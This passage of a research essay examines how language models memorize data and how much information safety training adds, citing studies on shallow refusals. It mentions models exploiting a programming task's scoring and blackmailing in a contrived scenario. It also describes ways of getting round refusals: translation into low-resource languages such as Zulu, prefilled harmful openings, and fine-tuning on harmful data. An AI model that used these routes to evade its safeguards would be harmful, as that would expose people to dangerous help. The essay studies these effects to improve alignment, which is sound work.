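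Even for facts, frequency alone does not determine what a model learns or forgets during pretraining, according to *LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of people and places more accurately than a search for matching words does. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examines models that continued pretraining on documents with updated information. Frequency was the best predictor of whether a model ever learned or retained the new facts, but even facts about well-known entities tended to appear and then fade. In one run of 100 passes over the same documents, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while the model's predictions of the text kept improving before levelling off. The model was compressing the documents better while recalling fewer of their facts, which suggests that the forgetting came more from how optimization works than from a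 lack of capacity.

### Why a good learner memorizes rare cases

Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, for many kinds of data, the best possible learner retains examples it has seen only once, so rarity is not always a reason to discard them.

A program that learns to recognize birds might train on photographs that fall into many small groups, such as one species seen from behind through leaves. A few groups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. In a training set of *n* photographs, some groups will appear exactly once. A few of those will hardly ever turn up again, so memorizing them gains almost nothing. Others make up about one photograph in *n*, and memorizing the label of the single example can correct the program's answers for the whole group.

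A learner cannot distinguish a useful one-off photograph from an outlier, so if it memorizes no one-off examples, it loses the useful ones too. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 groups, 50,000 training examples and group frequencies inversely proportional to rank. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's.

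Feldman also gives a definition of memorizing a label that anyone with enough computing power can test:

memorization = Pr(correct when trained with the example) − Pr(correct when trained without it)

Suppose a model gives the right label for an example 90% of the time when trained with it and 20% of the time when trained without it. The score is the difference, 0.7, and Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold for calling the label memorized. If an example scores near zero, the model could have worked out its label from the rest of the data.

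Experiments with image classifiers support the argument. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), many memorized examples clearly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, cites further support from language tasks but questions how far the theoretical settings resemble ordinary datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by arguing that a model can combine memorized rare cases to handle new ones.

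This seems to contradict the earlier calculation about refusals, in which the shortest description treated 25 refusals as noise because an exception took 120 bits to encode and saved fewer than that. Feldman's learner would memorize the first refusal. The results differ because minimum description length counts every bit of storage, while Feldman counts only errors on future cases and doesn't limit storage. Which calculation better describes a real model depends on how limited the model's storage is. When something does restrict memorization, Feldman's theory and the compression view both predict that most of the resulting errors will be on rare groups.

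The argument also depends on an assumption that may not hold for values. Memorizing one photograph helps with its group only if the program treats the group's other photographs the same way, a condition Feldman calls coupling. Suppose a safety dataset contains only one dangerous request written in verse, paired with a refusal. A model that memorizes the refusal might become more careful about dangerous requests in verse generally, or it might refuse only that poem.

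### Is there room for alignment data?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 50 million tokens of text about its values, and each token carries one bit that the model did not already have. At 3.6 bits per parameter,

capacity: 7 billion × 3.6 ≈ 25 billion bits

needed: 50 million × 1 = 50 million bits

share: 50 million ÷ 25 billion = 0.2%

One bit per token is only a guess. If familiar text compresses to about a tenth of its original size, the rate used earlier, a four-byte token takes roughly 3 bits, which raises the share to 0.6%. Also using Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per parameter raises it to about 3%. The conclusion holds even if either number is off by a fairly large amount.

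The figure of 25 billion bits is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the capacity experiments had 20 million parameters and this one has 350 times as many. Morris and colleagues also tested their capacity estimate indirectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using it to predict how well someone could tell whether a given text had been in the model's training data. They predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three dataset sizes and observed 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. These results support the trend, but the model tested was still less than a quarter of the size of the one in the example.

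Pretraining has presumably used most of the model's total capacity of 25 billion bits, since trillions of tokens compete for it. Anything new therefore probably displaces something old, but displacing 0.2% should not be difficult. The model that Tan and colleagues fine-tuned had already been pretrained, and it still stored about as many random bits as a model trained from scratch, probably by overwriting earlier information.

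Capacity could be a constraint in two situations. The clearer one is training a small adapter. The smallest LoRA adapter that Tan and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a Chinese open model, has 1.15 million parameters and stored about 2 bits in each, so the 50 million bits in the example are more than twenty times what it could hold. The second situation is training on a very large post-training set. At one bit per token, the 250 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning data for K2-Horizon 7B would come to ten times the model's capacity, so the examples about values would compete with code and tool use for space.

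If a model of this size loses a small alignment dataset when all its weights are in training, lack of room is unlikely to be the reason. The model may lower its loss more by using the bits for something else. Gu and colleagues, who explained their biography experiments as a knapsack problem, prove that the best model of a given capacity can learn nothing from a rare dataset even when it could easily hold all of it. They measured how often a fact must appear before a model learns it, and found that doubling the model's size lowers this threshold by slightly more than half. They found similar thresholds when they replaced the biographies with examples of how to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect is not confined to arbitrary facts.

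One remedy Gu and colleagues tested is to remove some of the data. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies mixed into web text. When they dropped half of the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared twice as often, accuracy rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of them, accuracy was again almost zero. For a developer who adds text about values to pretraining data, this suggests covering fewer principles and repeating each one more often.

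Allen-Zhu and Li had found a milder version of the same effect. They mixed useful biographies with "junk" ones that each appeared too rarely for the model to learn, with seven junk tokens for every useful one. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only 1.3-fold. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold. The number of parameters stayed the same throughout, so the differences came from how the model used them.

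These thresholds should matter most when developers mix text about values into a much larger dataset. In a separate stage of alignment training, the loss includes no web text to compete with, but a model could still fail to store an example, depending on the training method. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to the same accuracy on three-digit addition with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The adapter stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples with supervised fine-tuning. When they planted two-digit secrets in the training answers, it stored 92% of the bits with supervised fine-tuning and none with GRPO, because the model rarely guessed a secret and so rarely earned a reward for it. GRPO would have the same difficulty teaching a refusal or an admission of error that a model almost never produces by itself,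 even if the model had room to store it.

A model with enough capacity to memorize doesn't always do so. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where whole numbers wrap around at a fixed prime as hours do on a clock, using half of all possible questions. Some of the models had more than enough capacity to memorize every answer, but they learned the general rule without memorizing first. Models tended to memorize first only if they were large enough to do it faster than they could learn the rule. Similarly, whether a model learns a principle from its refusals or just a collection of refused requests may depend on which is quicker to learn.

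### Refusals in rarely used languages

Biographies and citations provide only indirect evidence about values. Comparing refusals across languages is a more direct test, because a model should refuse a dangerous request as firmly in Zulu, which makes up almost none of its training data, as in English, which makes up much of it.

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into a range of languages for *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of them in English and with 53% in Zulu. It complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of four rarely used languages, compared with 11% in at least one of four widely used languages other than English. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the size of the gap is probably a poor guide to current ones. But in 2025 a group of government AI safety institutes led by Singapore tested two open-weight models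 in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and still found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm.

This is what the compression view predicts if a model stores refusals partly as habits tied to particular languages. A model that had learned a single principle about harm, independent of language, should have refused harmful requests in any language it understood well enough to help with them. GPT-4 evidently understood many of the Zulu requests, since it gave usable answers. Its ability to answer had generalized further across languages than its tendency to refuse.

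Zulu is scarce in pretraining text and even scarcer in safety training, and the tests do not separate the effects of the two. Some failures may also occur because the model understands the words but does not recognize that they are dangerous. A cleaner experiment would keep the amount of Zulu in pretraining fixed, vary only the number of Zulu refusals in post-training, and compare the change in refusals with the change in performance on ordinary tasks.

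### The document recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

In late November 2025 Richard Weiss published a text of about 14,000 tokens that he had recovered from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The text describes the character and priorities that Anthropic wanted the model to have, including standards of honesty, how to weigh businesses' wishes against those of their users, and support for human oversight of AI. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document that the company had used to train Claude, partly through supervised learning. She said that the recovered versions were not always accurate but that most were pretty faithful. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which covers the same topics and others.

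Storage was not the obstacle, since at about 3 bits per token the document takes up some 45,000 bits, less than two millionths of the capacity estimated above for a model with 7 billion parameters. The document is also a very small part of Claude's training data. If the results on factual recall are a guide, a model that can reproduce so much of one text was probably trained on it, or on texts closely based on it, many times.

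The errors are harder to interpret. Commentators who compared the recovered text with the constitution think the model invented some passages. Imperfect recall would explain this well, because a model that has lost a paragraph will fill the gap with a likely one, which is hard to tell from the original in a document of this kind. Later reinforcement learning could also have changed Claude's recollection of the document, if it rewarded Claude for describing its values in a certain way. Or the passages might be genuine. Askell said at the time that Anthropic was still revising the document, so the company could have cut them before January.

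Anthropic did not publish the version it used in training, so the comparison is imperfect. If a passage appears only in the recovered text, Claude may have invented it or an editor may have deleted it from the published one, and nobody outside the company can check which. Even a perfect copy would not show that the model had acquired the values. Experiments that train models on a constitution and then observe their behaviour are better evidence of whether they have.

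## How much information does it take to align a pretrained model?

On the compression view, a value that a base model can already represent should take few bits to add. Researchers made a similar claim about assistants in general in 2023, and by 2026 others had found a way to quantify it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use when talking to people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Human judges tended to prefer the resulting model, LIMA, to a version of the same base model fine-tuned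 on 52,000 examples. The judges rated LIMA's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

The dataset was about 750,000 tokens. At the rate used earlier, roughly 3 bits per token, it would take up about 280 kilobytes.

LIMA's 1,000 training examples included 13 toxic or malicious requests, for which the researchers wrote answers that refused in whole or in part and explained why. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely 80% of the time. It responded safely to six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and was more likely to fail when the intent was only implied. If the 13 examples were as long as the others the researchers wrote, they total about 5,000 tokens, or 2 kilobytes when coded. That is very little information for a disposition to respond safely most of the time. But the same model might have refused some of the 30 requests after training on the other 987 examples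 alone, so the 13 may explain only part of the result.

The hypothesis was hard to test because its terms were vague. Some supporters pointed to how little data fine-tuning needs, others to how few weights it needs to change, and others to prompts that make a base model behave like an assistant without fine-tuning. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning, which they would not expect if the model already had the knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier studies showed superficial methods work to some degree but did not measure how much of alignment is superficial.

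### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues restated the hypothesis in terms of program length. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on *T* when it can use θ

This is a conditional description length for a task instead of a single string. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would take a very long program to solve from scratch take only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model. A short program may be enough for a target score of 70% accuracy while 95% takes a much longer one, so the continued improvement that critics cite doesn't refute the hypothesis.

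No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper bound, so the researchers looked for short programs of three kinds. The first contains a compressed prompt, with examples or an explanation of the task. The second contains training data compressed with prequential coding, so it trains the model as it decodes the data. The third contains the weights of a trained adapter, usually at 16 bits each. The researchers counted the Python script that ran everything toward the program's length, but not the software libraries or the work of finding the program.

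The experiments tested three open models on grade-school mathematics problems, English-to-French translation and instruction following. On the mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Much of the program must have been overhead, since the scripts for most methods took between 2,000 and 4,000 bits. Another half-kilobyte program raised Olmo 3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

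Reaching the best score found for a pretrained model took much longer programs than it did after post-training. After post-training, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) made almost no difference to the score, and the best scores were higher.

| Model and task | Best score from the pretrained model | Program length needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, mathematics | 67.6% | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) |
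| Olmo 3 7B, instruction following | 68.5% | 25 million bits (3 megabytes) |
| SmolLM3 3B, mathematics | 58.4% | 50 billion bits (6 gigabytes) |

With random weights instead of pretrained ones, Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1% on mathematics. So pretraining makes a good score possible, and post-training greatly reduces the information needed to reach it.

The figure of 6 gigabytes is probably far too high. It is roughly the space needed to store SmolLM3's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. But the researchers put the compressed mathematics dataset at only about 30 million bits, or just under 4 megabytes. A program containing that data and the training recipe should be able to rebuild the fine-tuned weights, so the true complexity is unlikely to be much above 4 megabytes. Another, less interesting explanation for the drop after post-training is that the models had practised the mathematics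 and instruction tests, since the post-training data for both model families included material for them. The researchers ran two further tasks to separate this effect from a more general one.

Reinforcement learning can work with even less information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same kind of mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. The model's accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and it generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

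They explain that a worked solution contains wording, layout and other details that don't matter for the answer, and supervised fine-tuning provides no signal that separates these from the parts that do. In reinforcement learning, all the useful information is in the reward. Four attempts at a problem, each marked right or wrong, provide at most 4 bits. This fits the earlier finding that an adapter stored planted secrets under supervised fine-tuning and none under GRPO.

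However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained and may have seen similar problems. In another comparison in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% instead of 76%, which suggests that some of the 15-point gain came from learning how to present an answer.

### From tasks to values

None of these tasks is a value. The instruction-following test checks rules that a program can score, such as "use only lowercase" or "do not use commas", while honesty needs a test that covers many situations, including ones where a lie would be convenient. Task complexity also depends heavily on the target score. One sentence in a prompt might be enough to make a base model refuse 80% of dangerous requests. Reaching 99.9%, including requests in Zulu or in verse, might take thousands of times more information, and a developer would care most about that last part. Measurements at modest scores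 are therefore weak evidence of how much information a dependable value requires.

The results offer some support for the prediction that a model needs less information to learn familiar dispositions than arbitrary ones. Olmo 3 7B needed five times as many bits to reach its best score on instruction following, which includes rules about commas and capitals, as on school mathematics, which is common in pretraining data. But these are different tests with different best scores, and all the figures are upper bounds. A proper comparison would train the same model on two rules of similar form, one familiar and one arbitrary, and count the bits it needs to follow each equally reliably.

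### What changes inside the model

Conklin and colleagues looked for the same division of labour between pretraining and post-training in models' internal activity. In their information bottleneck formula, they call I(X; Z), the information kept about the preceding text, complexity, and I(Y; Z), the information about the text that follows, expressivity. A model's optimality is the ratio

I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

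A ratio of 1 would mean that every bit retained about the past helps with predicting what comes next.

To estimate these quantities, they ran 10,000 samples of web text through each model and compared the direction of every internal vector with 100 random directions. This gives an entropy, H(Z), which is high when the vectors point all over the place and low when they cluster. The mutual information is the amount by which entropy falls, on average, once the token is known:

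I(X; Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) · H(Z | x)

The formula for preference information is the same, except that a label for whether people preferred or rejected an answer replaces the token. Preference information would be zero if preferred and rejected answers produced the same distribution of vectors.

Olmo 2 7B went through the two phases of pretraining mentioned earlier. It first gained expressivity, then slowly lost complexity from about the time the loss levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter model did the same, but the 1-billion-parameter model completed only the first phase, then oscillated and moved slowly away from optimal compression. Small models may not have enough parameters to compress so much data well.

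Across 47 models, average benchmark performance correlated more strongly with preference information (0.76) than with optimality (0.52). Instruction following also correlated with preference information (0.39), but hardly at all with optimality (0.07). The Llama and Gemma 3 models had more preference information after post-training, with little change in complexity, while earlier Gemma models showed no significant pattern. Where the pattern holds, it supports the paper's suggestion that post-training only edits what pretraining has compressed.

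It is less certain that preference information has much to do with values. The answers people preferred in this dataset were often just more correct or more relevant. A model that represents the difference between correct and incorrect answers would score well on this measure whatever its values, and would also do better on benchmarks.

The theory behind these measurements is also disputed. Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that deep networks first fit their data and then compress it, and that compression makes them generalize. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks trained on handwritten digits. In 2019 Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that the compression phase could depend on the neurons' activation function, and Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks could generalize without compressing. Conklin and colleagues answer part of these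 objections by finding both phases in large language models, but a correlation between compression and performance does not show that one causes the other.

A more basic objection is that I(X; Z) cannot fall if the model's internal vectors have unlimited precision. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite work showing that a transformer then maps different inputs to different vectors, so the exact representation never loses anything about its input. These measurements show a fall in the information visible at a fairly coarse resolution, which may still be the information the rest of the network can easily use. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that they are not estimating the true entropy, only a quantity that is useful for comparing models on the same data.

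### Which stage of post-training sets a model's values?

A more direct approach is to ask a model questions about values throughout post-training and see when its answers change. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues did this in *Value Drifts* (2025) with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They define a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance.

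Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. After Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and it was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts roughly matched the stances in the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the models picked up stances that nobody had set out to teach.

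The researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, using three methods. PPO is the reinforcement learning method with a reward model described earlier. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a saved copy of the model as the baseline. SimPO is similar but doesn't use the saved copy. With two popular datasets, the stances mostly stayed where supervised fine-tuning had left them. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although some were not so small. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

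The likely reason is that the better and worse answers usually took the same stance and differed in style or length, and such a pair carries no information about which stance to prefer. To check this, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, but PPO still left it unchanged.

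Compression alone does not easily explain the PPO result, because the data now contained a clear and simple regularity and the model had ample room to store it. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the lack of change to the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its earlier version, and they saw larger shifts when they weakened it. In this case the training objective determined whether the value changed.

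Stances on immigration are also a narrow measure of values, since a model can express a position without acting on it. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a broader test. They applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production versions. The fine-tuned and production models were very similar in how they handled ethical dilemmas, whether they refused harmful requests, and whether they cheated at a programming task by exploiting its scoring. The team had not expected this and warned against assuming it holds for other companies' models.

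The pattern Bhatia and colleagues found doesn't seem to hold for Olmo 3. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's preference dataset for concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected answers, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable features. They found signs that the data would weaken the model's safeguards, and models trained on it with DPO did become easier to talk into harmful answers than they had been after supervised fine-tuning. The preferred and rejected answers in this dataset presumably differed in compliance, while those in Bhatia and colleagues' datasets differed little in political stance.

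Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values grew stronger in Olmo 3 7B during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. They tried to predict the DPO changes from the preference data without training on it. For each pair, they took the difference between the model's internal activity on the preferred and the rejected answer, and measured how far that difference pointed in the direction associated with each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74.

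The researchers found that most of the change came from a lower tendency to refuse. A model that refuses less will score lower on every value that a refusal can express. Their method may have detected only that, so it is still unclear whether anyone can predict how a dataset will change each value before training on it. The result also suggests that what looks like many values in a test may be one disposition in the model, which would take far fewer bits to store, and a single change could weaken all of those values.

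### If a value takes few bits to add, does it take few to remove?

The information needed to get from model *A* to model *B* can be very different from the information needed to get back. A value that post-training adds with a few kilobytes of information may therefore take more than a few kilobytes to remove.

Rounding is a simple example. Let *A* be a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, and let *B* be the same model with each weight rounded to 4 bits. A short program turns *A* into *B*, so K(B | A) is small. Going back means restoring the 12 lost bits of every weight, so K(A | B) could be as much as 84 billion bits. The general rule, up to a comparatively small correction, is

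K(A | B) − K(B | A) ≈ K(A) − K(B)

The two directions require the same amount of information only if the two models contain the same total amount. A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same number of weights, so their totals may well be close. But a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits, so a difference of one part in a million would be 112,000 bits, or 14 kilobytes. That is several times the 2 kilobytes that the 13 safety examples in LIMA take up.

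Someone who wants to remove a value rarely needs to recover the exact base model, which they can simply download for many open models, including Llama and Gemma. They usually want the assistant without its refusals, and any of a huge number of slightly different models would do. Removing a value is therefore probably easier than adding it. To refuse only dangerous requests, a model has to distinguish them from harmless ones, but it can comply with everything without making that distinction. The change that removes refusals can therefore take little information to describe, even if training them in took a lot.

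Removing a behavior can also take more information than adding it if the removal has to leave other behaviors intact. Suppose training on refusals has also made a model more careful about medical advice. Removing the refusals while keeping that care requires specifying how to distinguish the two, which the original training didn't require.

The available measurements do not show whether adding a tendency to refuse takes fewer bits than removing one. The 2 kilobytes for LIMA's safety examples are an upper bound on adding it. To remove it, a program could translate each request into Zulu and the answer back again, a method that often worked on GPT-4. If translation software is not counted toward the program's length, the program might take up half a kilobyte. But this is also an upper bound, for a different model and target score, and two upper bounds cannot show which true length is smaller.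 Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using task complexity to measure how much easier a model's release makes an unsafe task. Applying the same method to both adding and removing refusal in one model would give a fairer comparison, though still between upper bounds.

Even an exact figure for the information needed to align a model would mainly concern deliberate removal of that alignment. If a short program can remove refusals, someone could remove them by looking for that program. A company fine-tuning a model on customer emails isn't looking for it, and whether its training accidentally weakens refusals depends on the direction in which those emails move the weights. Olmo 3, for example, lost some of its safeguards when it was trained on a preference dataset that its developers had curated to improve it.

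Developers can also struggle to remove traits they never wanted. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that deleting the supervised fine-tuning examples that displayed a bad trait often worked surprisingly poorly, even though many of Gemini's safety-related properties seemed to come from that stage of training. The traits they studied included negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. One possible explanation is that the remaining examples still carry enough information to select the trait, even if none of them displays it openly. If a model needs only a few bits of information to acquire a trait, a filter has to remove nearly all of that information to prevent it.

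## Is safety training only a few tokens deep?

If post-training makes the smallest change that fits its examples, comparing an aligned model with its base model token by token should reveal that change. Researchers who have made this comparison report that the two models differ most in the first few words of a reply, a pattern they call shallow alignment. The finding adds to the superficial alignment hypothesis by specifying where in a reply the change is concentrated. It also bears on whether models learn a value faithfully in the first place.

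### The opening words of a refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) studied the base and aligned versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B. Given 330 harmful instructions, the aligned Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

The researchers then gave the first words of a refusal to the base models, which had no safety training, and let them write the rest. They used GPT-4 to judge how many of the replies were harmful.

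| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2 7B, harmful replies | Gemma 7B, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When given the longest opening, the base models looked about as safe as the aligned models, which gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time without a supplied opening. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely then do what they were asked, and a base model learns this from its pretraining text. Training could therefore make a base model look safe just by making such an opening more likely.

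To find out whether real safety training had done this, Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. At every token of these answers, they measured the KL divergence between the aligned model's and the base model's next-token predictions. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted the rest of it much as the base model did.

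This is possible because training can make a 100-token answer a thousand times less likely by making its first token a thousand times less likely and leaving the probabilities of the other 99 unchanged. The harmful answer is then rare, but anything that gets the model past its usual opening, deliberately or by accident, can bring back the base model's behaviour.

### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues first tried adding training replies that start a harmful answer, break off and refuse. Human writers and the model itself are unlikely to produce such text because it is incoherent. They fine-tuned the aligned Llama on 256 harmful instructions. Half the time the training reply was an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it gave 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before refusing. They mixed in harmless instructions, with the model's original answers, to preserve its other abilities.

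Before this training, the aligned model continued with a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when its reply already contained five tokens of one, and 57.0% of the time when it contained 40. After the training, those rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its predictions also diverged further from the base model's at later positions, but the tests of behaviour matter more because KL divergence does not show whether a change is an improvement. The training helped less against prompts optimized by computer to defeat refusals, whose success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove the refusals.

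The second remedy addresses that problem, so it concerns survival under later training. When the researchers fine-tuned the aligned Llama on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They therefore designed a loss that resists change there. It multiplies the usual gradient at position *t* by

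2σ(−βₜ · log(new probability / aligned model's probability))

where σ is the logistic function. Before any fine-tuning the two probabilities are equal and the multiplier is 1. Suppose the fine-tuned model now gives a token 2.7 times the probability that the aligned model gave it. With β = 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, the multiplier drops to 0.24. With β = 0.1, which they used from the sixth token on, it is still 0.95. (The first token had β = 0.5.)

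After full training on the 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful replies 88.9% of the time with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the new one. The new loss also helped when the training data was harmless. Training Llama to summarize conversations raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4% with the ordinary loss but only to 3.2% with the new one, and the summaries were almost as good. The new loss reduced performance more on school mathematics, where accuracy reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%, and the ordinary loss did little damage to refusals there. Protecting mainly five tokens preserved most of the refusals, which is further evidence that the refusals depended on those tokens.

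### Why the opening is the cheapest place to change

In the compression view, a small change saves the most bits at the opening of a response. Suppose a base model gives the opening "I cannot fulfill" a probability of about 1/1,000 after a harmful request. Encoding that opening takes about 10 bits, so training that makes it almost certain saves about 10 bits on every refusal.

The rest of the refusal is easier to predict, but it still takes many bits to encode. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured the probability that two Llama base models gave to each successive token of 256 refusals. It rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They count values around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose, but a token with probability 0.5 still takes one bit to encode. At that rate, the rest of one 325-token refusal from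 the aligned Llama would take over 300 bits, thirty times as many as the opening.

Most of those 300 bits probably encode the choice between phrasings that mean the same thing, and excess description length leaves those bits out. The bits in the opening are different because nearly all refusals open alike, so a model can learn the pattern once and save bits on every example. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 50 harmful requests to an aligned Llama-2 and found that 96% of its refusals began "I cannot fulfill" and the other 4% "I apologize".

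This explains why refusals need little change after their first words. It doesn't by itself explain why an aligned model continues a harmful answer that has already been started, as Qi and colleagues measured. Ordinary safety data contain no replies that start badly and recover, so a model that refuses only at the start of a reply fits the data as well as one that would refuse at any point. If the broader rule takes even a few more bits to describe, those bits don't improve the fit, and the narrower rule gives the shorter total description. Adding recovery examples changes this because the narrower rule no longer fits the data.

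It is unclear whether the broader rule takes more bits. In English, "refuse if this is harmful" is shorter than "refuse if this is harmful and the reply has not begun". But a base model strongly tends to continue a text as it began, and the broader rule has to override that tendency. The broader rule may well be longer when measured as a change to the base model, but nobody seems to have measured it.

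### Would it happen without compression?

Gu, Wang and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to three other causes: the way people write refusals, penalties for departing from the base model, and the influence of early tokens on later ones.

The first explanation is largely compatible with the compression view. People refuse at the start of a reply because it would be strange to give half of a dangerous answer and then decline to finish, so refusals in the training data usually come at the start. The compression view predicts what a model will learn from such data.

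Penalties for departing from the base model are a more serious rival. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that minimizes expected harm plus the KL divergence from the base model. Young asks how much each token settles about whether the finished reply will be harmful, and calls this the token's harm information:

harm information at *t* = average of (expected harm after token *t* − expected harm before it)²

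The variance in harm between replies is the sum of the contributions from each token position. Suppose half of a model's replies to a request are harmful and score 1, and the rest score 0, so the variance is 0.25. If the first token determines whether the reply is harmful, it contributes all 0.25 and later tokens contribute nothing. If the first token only moves the chance of harm to 0.9 or 0.1, it contributes 0.16 and later tokens contribute the other 0.09.

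Young proves that a position with no harm information contributes nothing to the gradient of expected harm, however long or well the model trains. When the weight on harm is small, the best model's KL divergence from the base model at each position is at most proportional to the harm information there. So if the opening settles whether a reply is harmful, training leaves the later positions near the base model. Adding a penalty for failing to recover from a bad start restores the training signal at those positions. In Young's solution, the penalty adds a constant to the log-odds of returning to a refusal, and a constant of 5 raises a 1% chance of recovery to 60%.

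This too is a minimal edit, but by a different measure. The KL penalty measures how much the model's output changes, while description length counts the bits needed to specify a change in its weights. A few bits of new information in the weights could change the output at every position, for instance by making the model switch to French.

Early tokens are influential partly because of how gradient descent works. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, point out that an early token affects every later prediction, so the weights behind it receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token affects little beyond its own term. Lyu and colleagues add that a model learns little from tokens it already predicts confidently. For a target token with probability *p*, the gradient that raises its score has size 1 − *p*,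 which is 0.999 for a token at 1/1,000 and 0.01 for one at 99%. They prove that this is enough to make alignment shallow if the base model is nearly certain of every token after the opening. At the probabilities they treat as realistic, the gradient would still be about 0.5, so the theorem describes a much stronger effect than real models are likely to show.

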